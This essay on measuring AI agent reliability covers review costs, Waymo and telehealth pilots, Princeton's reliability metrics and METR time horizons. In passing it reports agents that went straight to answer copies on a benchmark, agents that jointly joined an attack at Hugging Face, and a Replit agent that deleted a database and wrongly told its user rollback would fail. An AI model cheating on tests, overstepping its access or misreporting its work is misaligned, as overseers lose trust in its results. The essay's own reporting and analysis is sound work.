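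Renewals are harder to justify this way. If a wrong renewal of a diabetes drug led to a hospital stay costing 20,000 dollars, the break-even error rate would be 0.025 percent, and showing that the actual rate is no higher would take 12,000 cases without such an error. Doctronic's defenders can fairly answer that a renewal repeats a doctor's earlier decision, that pharmacists can still query it, and that patients who run out of medicine come to harm too. Doctronic also says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

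The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations before launch. If every disagreement counted as a failure and the rate were 4 percent, the chance of 100 patients without a failure would be under 2 percent. Utah's regulators instead look at how serious the disagreements are, and at three months they reported none in the Doctronic pilot above "minor-to-moderate" risk. That is reasonable, but agreement is an imperfect measure of safety. Doctronic's reviewers judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about another medicine, they might have missed the problem too.

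Spot checks guard against a sudden deterioration, which is roughly the job Deming gave to occasional inspection in a factory. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor checks 100 of them. If the failure rate jumped to 5 percent, a month's sample would have only a 0.6 percent chance of containing no failures, so the doctor would almost certainly notice. But proving a rate below 0.1 percent with samples of this size would take 30 months without a failure, and the pilots last 12.

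### The miles needed for cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car did no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the driverless car's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

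Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's first figure, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths at all. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to judge its effect on deaths, and folds them into the serious-injury category. Even there, the evidence for a single city can be thin. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had no serious crashes, so the rule of three gives the highest rate consistent with each record:

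| Area | Rider-only miles | Highest plausible rate of serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

A perfect record in Atlanta does not yet show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes there than human drivers do. The case for Atlanta depends on data from other cities and on the assumption that the same software behaves much the same way on different streets. Waymo also combines the miles from its many software and hardware versions, because no single version has driven enough.

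Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, before it had driven enough miles to show that its cars had serious crashes no more often than human drivers. By the same arithmetic, even no serious crashes in all 6.1 million Phoenix miles, simulated rescues included, would have shown only that the rate was probably at most 0.49 per million miles. The human rate on the Phoenix streets Waymo serves is about 0.10. The decision to launch must therefore have depended largely on other evidence. Waymo describes a "safety case", a structured argument from tests, simulations and engineering analysis that a version of the system poses no unreasonable risk. In one such study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other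 driver.

Some people would call that reckless, since the public carried part of the risk while the evidence accumulated. In response, Waymo cites a different RAND study, which modeled the choice and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model supports early release only if the cars are already slightly safer at the start, and a small advantage takes more miles to demonstrate than a large one.

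### Whether general agents can earn trust the same way

Karpathy uses self-driving as a guide to how long agents will take, but it also shows what kind of proof they would need, which is harder for general agents to provide. Miles of city driving are similar enough to count together, crashes are easy to recognise, and police and insurers have decades of records on human drivers. Nolla's system picks from a fixed list, so its cases are comparable too.

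Much office work offers nothing like this. Timothy B. Lee observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that AI benchmarks use well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas at work it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. An agent that drafts a contract on Monday and reorganises a database on Tuesday has completed one trial of each task. Testers could still count failures across thousands of varied tasks, but the result would describe only that mix and would be less useful to a customer with a different one.

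Checking also gets expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least 50 dollars an hour to work on its test tasks. If checking each trial took an hour at that rate, checking 3,000 trials would cost 150,000 dollars and checking 300,000 would cost 15 million.

The rule of three also assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. That is roughly true of taxis on different streets, although a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The assumption was false at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents joined the same attack after exchanging messages. OpenAI would have learned little about that risk from thousands of failure-free trials of agents working alone.

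None of this rules out unsupervised software agents, but it favours those with narrow jobs. The refund desk, where 119 clean cases could show that review was no longer worth its cost, is much closer to acne prescribing than to general office work. A business could follow Utah's example by fixing a list of permitted actions, then moving from approving each action beforehand to reviewing it afterwards, and finally to checking only samples. Regulators have added a useful step for two newer Utah pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both need written approval before reducing human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients will not be enough.

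### When mistakes can be undone

A defender of general agents can reply that driving sets the wrong standard, because a crash is permanent, while a programmer can reverse a bad code change and an author can throw away a bad draft. By the review formula, if undoing a mistake cuts the loss from 200 dollars to 20, a 5-dollar review stops being worthwhile once the failure rate is below 25 percent, and 11 trials without a failure are enough to show that it is. On this view, many agents need no supervision beyond a good way to undo their mistakes.

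This reply is strong for work inside a system with backups, and it is a good reason to let agents write code on a separate copy long before letting them send payments. It is weaker once the work leaves that system. A company can't recall a customer's private data after an agent has sent it out, and although a patient can stop using a cream, they can't undo a dangerous drug interaction.

Undoing a mistake also requires somebody to notice it in time. A crash is obvious, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for months while other people build on it. Lemkin noticed his missing database quickly and still nearly lost it, because the agent told him the rollback would not work.

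## Princeton's measurements of agent reliability

People who use an agent for varied office work see few comparable trials, but researchers can create them by giving the agent the same tasks several times under controlled conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 language models and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They found that over about two years of releases, agents had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable.

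### The tests

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading or calculation, each with one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90 percent right. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer who might want an earlier flight or a refund, and it passes if it leaves the airline's database in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

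Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero for models that allowed it. Results can still differ between runs because rounding on the provider's computers varies with their load.

The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five times as a hurried typist might, so that a long question about the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In separate runs, the team introduced faults such as timeouts or server errors into 20 percent of tool calls, or changed the format of data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and marked any rules the agent had broken.

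From these data the team calculated twelve metrics, all on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The agent passes a task every time or fails it every time |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Successful runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Successful runs take the actions in a similar order |
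| Consistency | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Rewording | Accuracy holds up when the instructions change but their meaning does not |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
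| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent is more confident on tasks it passes than on tasks it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | Stated confidence is close to the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The violations that do occur are minor |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has its own score.

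### Consistency

Let *p* be the share of the five runs in which an agent passes a given task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent passes half the time. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the task's outcome consistency:

1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)².

The agent's outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the fraction of runs in which it passes a task. Five passes out of five score 1, four score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures repeatability rather than quality. In the GAIA scores on Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent, which got 12.9 percent of the questions right, and the most accurate, which got 79.2 percent right, both had an outcome consistency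 of 0.84.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87, averaged over both benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA. A task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, depending on how the five runs split, so GPT-5.5 answered between 42 and 63 percent of the questions correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. A business that tried the agent once on each question would not know which successes the agent would repeat. The consistency figures in the February 2026 preprint are too low because its formula gave every task with mixed results a zero. The team corrected the mistake after four readers spotted it.

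Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for the mix of actions and 0.61 for their order. This matters to anyone who audits agents by reading their logs, because an agent's log differs each time it completes the same task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource use on GAIA. Under the study's formula, this means its cost, time and similar quantities typically varied by about half their average from run to run.

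Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. The Princeton group attributes this to more capable models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more between attempts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Robustness

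Each robustness metric divides an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and for changed formats. The fault test was milder than its 20 percent fault rate suggests. In the paper's code outline, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30, then 50, then 70 percent chance of success. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 percent, so only about 2 percent of all calls still fail after the retries. High scores on this test show that agents cope with brief faults, but are little evidence of how they would handle a tool that stays broken for hours.

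Rewording did more harm, and the harm varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA fell from 79 to about 70 percent when the questions were put in casual language, a score of 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a year older, fell from 47 to about 32 percent, a score of 0.69. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. An airline request leads to a narrow set of valid steps however the customer phrases it, while an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended question may run a different web search and compound the error at each step.

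### Calibration and discrimination

The paper recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot gave no sign that it might be wrong, but the airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

Confidence ratings can be good in two ways. *Calibration* means that the ratings match the agent's success rate, so an agent should succeed on 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 percent confidence. *Discrimination* means that the agent gives higher ratings to the tasks it passes than to the tasks it fails. An agent that passes 70 tasks in 100 and reports 70 percent confidence every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it instead reported 95 percent on every task it passed and 90 percent on every task it failed, it would be badly overconfident, but its ratings would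 separate the passes from the failures perfectly.

Discrimination is more useful to an owner deciding which tasks to review. Suppose the refund agent fails on 5 tasks in every 100, a wrong refund still loses 200 dollars, and reviewing a task costs 5 dollars and always catches a mistake. With perfect discrimination, the five failures have the lowest ratings, so the owner can review only those tasks, spending 25 dollars to avoid a loss of 1,000. If the ratings carry no information, reviewing five tasks catches 0.25 failures on average, which avoids a loss of only 50 dollars. The owner would then do better to review all 100 tasks, spending 500 dollars to avoid the full 1,000-dollar loss.

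The study scores discrimination as the chance that an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen task it passed than to one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. The two scores can diverge, as they do for Google's models on GAIA. The scores come from Princeton University's *Provider*.

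| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

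The average gap between confidence and success narrowed from 37 percentage points in the earlier Flash model to 21 in Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, fell almost to chance.

Across all 15 models, the team found that calibration clearly improved, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. Its predecessor scored 0.57, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, discrimination stayed flat or got worse.

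The ratings come from asking the agent, which may not be the best way to find out what a model knows. Researchers can also study a model's internal probabilities or train a second system to predict its failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent because businesses that use a model through its developer's public interface usually cannot see inside it.

### Why safety has its own score

The safety score is 1 minus the frequency of an agent's rule violations multiplied by their severity. A minor violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1 percent of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, though few people would consider the two equally safe. Averaging the safety score with three others would hide the difference further. Rabanser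 and colleagues want an owner to treat any worsening in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores.

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of its τ-bench tasks. If the refund desk had the same rate and lost 200 dollars per violation, the average loss would be 12.80 dollars a task, and a 5-dollar review would still be worth buying.

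### How small the gains were

The least accurate agent in the study passed 16.7 percent of its tasks, averaged over both benchmarks, and the most accurate passed 80 percent. Their overall reliability scores were 0.69 and 0.85, and no agent scored above 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues describe the reliability gains over 24 months as small, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

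Part of the contrast between reliability and accuracy comes from how reliability is scored. An agent that almost always fails still scores high on consistency, so reliability scores cluster near the top of the scale, and their rate of improvement is hard to compare with that of accuracy. Gemini's reliability score rose from 0.74 to 0.84 in 13 months, which looks modest beside a 32-point rise in accuracy. Over the same period, its shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell 38 percent, from 0.26 to 0.16, while its failure rate fell 61 percent. Reliability still lagged, but by less than it appears from the raw numbers.

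The score also depends on accuracy more than its designers intended. The Brier score takes the gap between stated confidence and outcome on each task, squares it, averages the squares and subtracts the average from 1. An agent with accuracy *a* that always states *a* as its confidence gets 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), even if it can't tell which tasks it will get right. At 46.7 percent accuracy that is 0.75, and at 79.2 percent it is 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80, so it would have done better by answering "79 percent" every time. Some of the improvement in overall reliability therefore reflects higher accuracy, which strengthens the Princeton group's case that the rest has improved slowly.

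### The limits of the evidence

GAIA and τ-bench cover a narrow slice of the work that agents do. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so each task changes an agent's accuracy by nearly four points. The team used one harness for each benchmark, and other harnesses might have produced a different pattern, especially the elaborate ones that developers build for their own coding agents. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a violation, which can be wrong. The team also set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in a product that uses a higher setting to get better answers.

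The team had to repair the GAIA test as well. Some agents had access to a folder that contained the answers, and in many runs agents went straight to websites that host copies of them. In the final version, the team blocked both routes and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every question with a spreadsheet attached. Flaws like these can raise or lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to the model.

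Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics would have exposed the weaknesses behind some well-known failures. For the Replit deletion, they cite tests of whether a ban on deleting the database still works when the wording changes. Their claim is plausible, but they did not run those tests on Replit's agent.

The study includes no models newer than May 2026. The GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 families on Gray Swan's tracker all came later, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued.

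### The Princeton group's answer to the gap question

The group expects unreliability to keep agents out of many jobs unless developers work on it as a goal separate from accuracy. Its best evidence is that the dimensions improved at different speeds. Consistency and discrimination mostly did not rise along with calibration and compliance, though they should have if reliability came with capability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for better calibration and fewer violations, but they cannot confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. Those two dimensions may just be easier to improve.

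Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan hold this view tentatively. In *New Paper*, their post on the preprint, they leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve agents across the board or whether each weakness will take painstaking work to fix. They also list reasons they could be wrong.

The researchers' choice of metrics is partly subjective. To limit this, they borrowed their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and chose the list of metrics before running any experiments. Some people will still reject parts of the list. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. The researchers tell owners to drop any metric that doesn't suit the agent's job.

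A more serious objection is that high enough accuracy could make the other measurements irrelevant. The mathematics supports this when accuracy is very high. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80 percent accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for erratic behaviour, but it rises to 0.96 at 99 percent.

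The group agrees that perfect accuracy would settle the matter, but says agents are far from it. It puts the accuracy needed for high-stakes work without supervision at 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and doubts that agents built on language models are on course to get there. Starting from 80 percent, an agent would have to fail 200 times less often to reach the lower figure and 20,000 times less often to reach the higher one. The group adds that perfect scores will stay out of reach because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This is a weaker reply for an owner, because harder benchmarks don't make work such as handling refunds any harder.

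The strength of the objection depends on how much a mistake costs. Reviewing the 50,000-dollar payments saves money until the agent reaches four nines (99.99 percent), which is within the group's range. For the refunds, that threshold is only 97.5 percent, so higher accuracy on that one job could make review unnecessary, even if the remaining mistakes were random.

The remaining objection is that reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through the Princeton researchers' February data reaches 100 percent reliability in about three years. They do not believe this projection, because they expect each additional nine of reliability (from 90 to 99 percent, then to 99.9) to be as hard to gain as the one before. Karpathy shares this assumption and calls it the "march of nines".

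The forecast depends more on which of these assumptions is used than on the data. Suppose the overall score rose from 0.80 to 0.85 in the past year. If it keeps gaining 0.05 a year, it will reach 1.00 in three years. If the shortfall instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion each year, as it did from 0.20 to 0.15, it will take about nine years to fall to 0.01 and about 17 to fall to 0.001. Two years of scores between 0.7 and 0.9 fit either curve about equally well. The second is more believable, since a straight line would pass the maximum score in the fourth year. But even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it could take less time than the last if the effort that goes into agents keeps growing.

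### Guessing and abstaining in late 2026

More recent evidence on whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The test lets a model decline to answer. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm reports the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", and it amounts to how often a model guesses when it does not know.

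The fall figures come from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The spring figures, for models that are also in the Princeton study, come from the newsletter karozieminski.

| Developer | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 86% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 36% | Claude Opus 5.5: 50% |
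| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 50% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 11%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4% |

If the test stayed the same, Google's models improved greatly in about half a year, OpenAI's improved but still guess most of the time, and Anthropic's got worse. All three developers' models became more capable over those months, so capability alone does not explain the changes. That favours the Princeton group's view that self-knowledge needs separate work. Google's result also shows that progress can be fast, which one would not expect from the group's comparison to nines.

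A model with a lower rate can be less accurate. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest, which gives 177 wrong answers. Another answers 300 correctly and guesses wrong on only 30 percent of the rest, which gives 210. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate but be useless. The rate still matters for unsupervised work, because an agent that abstains can hand the case to a person, while one that guesses wrong leaves a mistake for someone to find.

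A model can also do well on one aspect of reliability and poorly on another. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models on Gray Swan's tracker, but it guesses on 59 percent of the questions it gets wrong or skips. An owner who chose it because it cheated least would still need a way to catch its confident errors.

GPT-5.5 guessed on 86 percent of the questions it could not answer, but in the Princeton tests its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with a discrimination score of 0.76 on GAIA. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can detect some of its own uncertainty and still answer. If so, a business would learn more by asking for a confidence rating on every task than by waiting for the agent to decline.

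## METR's time horizons and the step from 50 to 99 percent success

The Princeton group's scores cover only two years. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has estimated how long a task AI models can complete, starting with models from 2019, and that length has grown exponentially. But the headline figure is for tasks that a model fails half the time, and few owners would leave an agent alone with those. How soon agents will complete the same tasks 99 percent of the time depends on how their success rate falls as tasks get longer, and researchers know much less about that than about the growth trend.

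### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can.

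METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours, but the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, so a single slow worker raises it less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates by experts or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

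The agent then attempts each task six times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. People check the runs that look like cheating and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *T*₅₀, the 50 percent horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 paper, the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes and the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes.

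A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent success can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. By the Princeton group's formula, that is an outcome consistency of between 0.67 and 0.81, well within the range the group measured on its own tests. An owner who could recognise the tasks that GPT-5 always passes could safely hand them over, but the horizon doesn't show which ones they are.

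### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. By May the set had few tasks hard enough to test the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

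METR therefore built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This roughly matches the rise from one hour to 27 in the 20 or so months between the two reports, which is a little under five doublings, or about one every four months.

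The November update also covers work that software cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

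Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because it needs a reward for each attempt. A program can check whether code runs or a proof holds, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of graded attempts. Nobody can grade a choice of research direction that way, because it may take months to find out whether it was good. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study, told MIT Technology Review that the shortfall on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

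The same feature that makes a task hard to train on makes it hard to review. A reviewer needs longer to judge a research plan than a refund, and will miss more of the plan's flaws. In the review formula, this raises the cost per task and lowers the share of errors caught, so human review gives the least benefit for its cost in the kind of work where agents are weakest.

### Why METR reports no 99 percent horizon

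METR could in principle find where its curve crosses 99 percent, but it chooses not to publish the result, partly because it has too few trials. By the rule of three, showing 99 percent success at a single task length takes about 300 runs without a failure, and a full METR evaluation has only about 1,000 runs across all lengths. The tasks would also have to be very short, and short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

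Faulty tasks also make 99 percent success hard to measure. If one task in 50 had a scoring error that rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would pass only 98 percent of the tasks and appear unable to reach 99 percent. The same error would hardly affect the 50 percent time horizon.

METR expects the 99 percent horizon to grow at about the same rate as the others. In the March 2025 paper, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. This is decent evidence about the growth rate, but it doesn't show how long the 99 percent horizon is to begin with. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that without data at 95 or 99 percent nobody knows whether the curves will continue. He concludes that a graph of 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance". That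 is right as a description of what METR measured. Whether the 50 percent figures can be used to estimate the 99 percent horizon depends on the shape of the curve between them.

### The half-life model

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple shape, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. His idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Ord suggested that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom, which is no likelier to decay in its second hour than in its first. The agent then has a half-life, which equals its 50 percent horizon:

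chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

Suppose a long task is a chain of steps, and agents are so bad at recovering from mistakes that failing any step means failing the whole task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

Taking logarithms gives the longest task that an agent completes with probability *p*:

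*t* = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The multiplier for 80 percent success is 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured figure was 15/59, or 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The multiplier for 99 percent is 0.0145, or about one seventieth, and each further nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the task length by about ten.

### A hazard rate that falls

Ord withdrew the constant rate nine months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. It has one extra number, the shape parameter *k*:

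chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since an extra parameter always lets a curve fit better. The values of *k* cluster around 0.6 and have barely changed as models improved, so progress has come almost entirely from stretching the whole curve toward longer tasks.

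For the people METR timed, *k* is about 0.37, so their success falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. About half of them completed tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent completed tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the 12-hour figure would be 0.5^8, or 0.4 percent. (Ord's first essay gives 6.25 percent, which is the figure for six hours.) With *k* at 0.37, it would be 22 percent, close to what METR observed. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50 percent horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

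A falling hazard may mean that agents recover from some mistakes, but it can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete 72 percent of one-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then predict 26 percent success on four-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 41 percent, mostly from the easier half. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay and noted that a mixture of people with different abilities would have the same effect on the human curve. If a mixture is the explanation, an owner who can sort the easy tasks from the hard ones would get much better reliability on the easy ones than the overall curve suggests.

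Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's own, which fits slightly better, but not by enough to settle which is right. The two curves nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success, but at 99 percent the Weibull horizon is one twentieth as long as METR's. Ord leans slightly toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but his main conclusion is that nobody knows the 99 percent horizons.

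### From 27 hours to 99 percent

The table applies both of Ord's formulas to the November 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, to show how much the horizons at higher success rates depend on the choice of curve. Lengths are in human working time.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
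| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.8 seconds |

Suppose an owner wants an agent that completes eight-hour tasks 99 percent of the time. Under constant hazard, the 99 percent horizon has to grow about 20-fold, from 23 minutes to eight hours, which takes 4.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would get there about 16 months after November 2026, in spring 2028. With *k* at 0.6, the horizon has to grow about 340-fold, which takes 8.4 doublings, or about 30 months, and would get there in spring 2029.

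This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, and it assumes that *k* and the doubling time stay the same. The first date does not depend on the constant-hazard assumption that Ord gave up. If the 99 percent horizon is 20 times higher on METR's curve than on the Weibull, it is about 28 minutes and the wait is about 15 months. The doubling time matters more, since with the seven-month doubling time in the March 2025 paper, the two waits would be about 30 and 59 months.

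The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long each step in Karpathy's march of nines takes. Under constant hazard, each extra nine makes the horizon ten times shorter, which takes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months, to recover. With *k* at 0.6, each nine makes the horizon 46 times shorter, which takes 20 months to recover. Karpathy and the Princeton group also expect each nine to take equal time, but here that follows from ordinary progress on the 50 percent horizon, with no separate work on reliability. If METR's trend holds at every success rate, the answer to the gap question is fairly optimistic. The evidence for that condition comes from two success rates, 50 and 80 percent, and METR takes both horizons from a single fitted curve.

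There is also reason to doubt that any smooth curve works for short tasks. The formulas assume that a shorter task is always easier. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, without choosing the curve's shape in advance. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of two to 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

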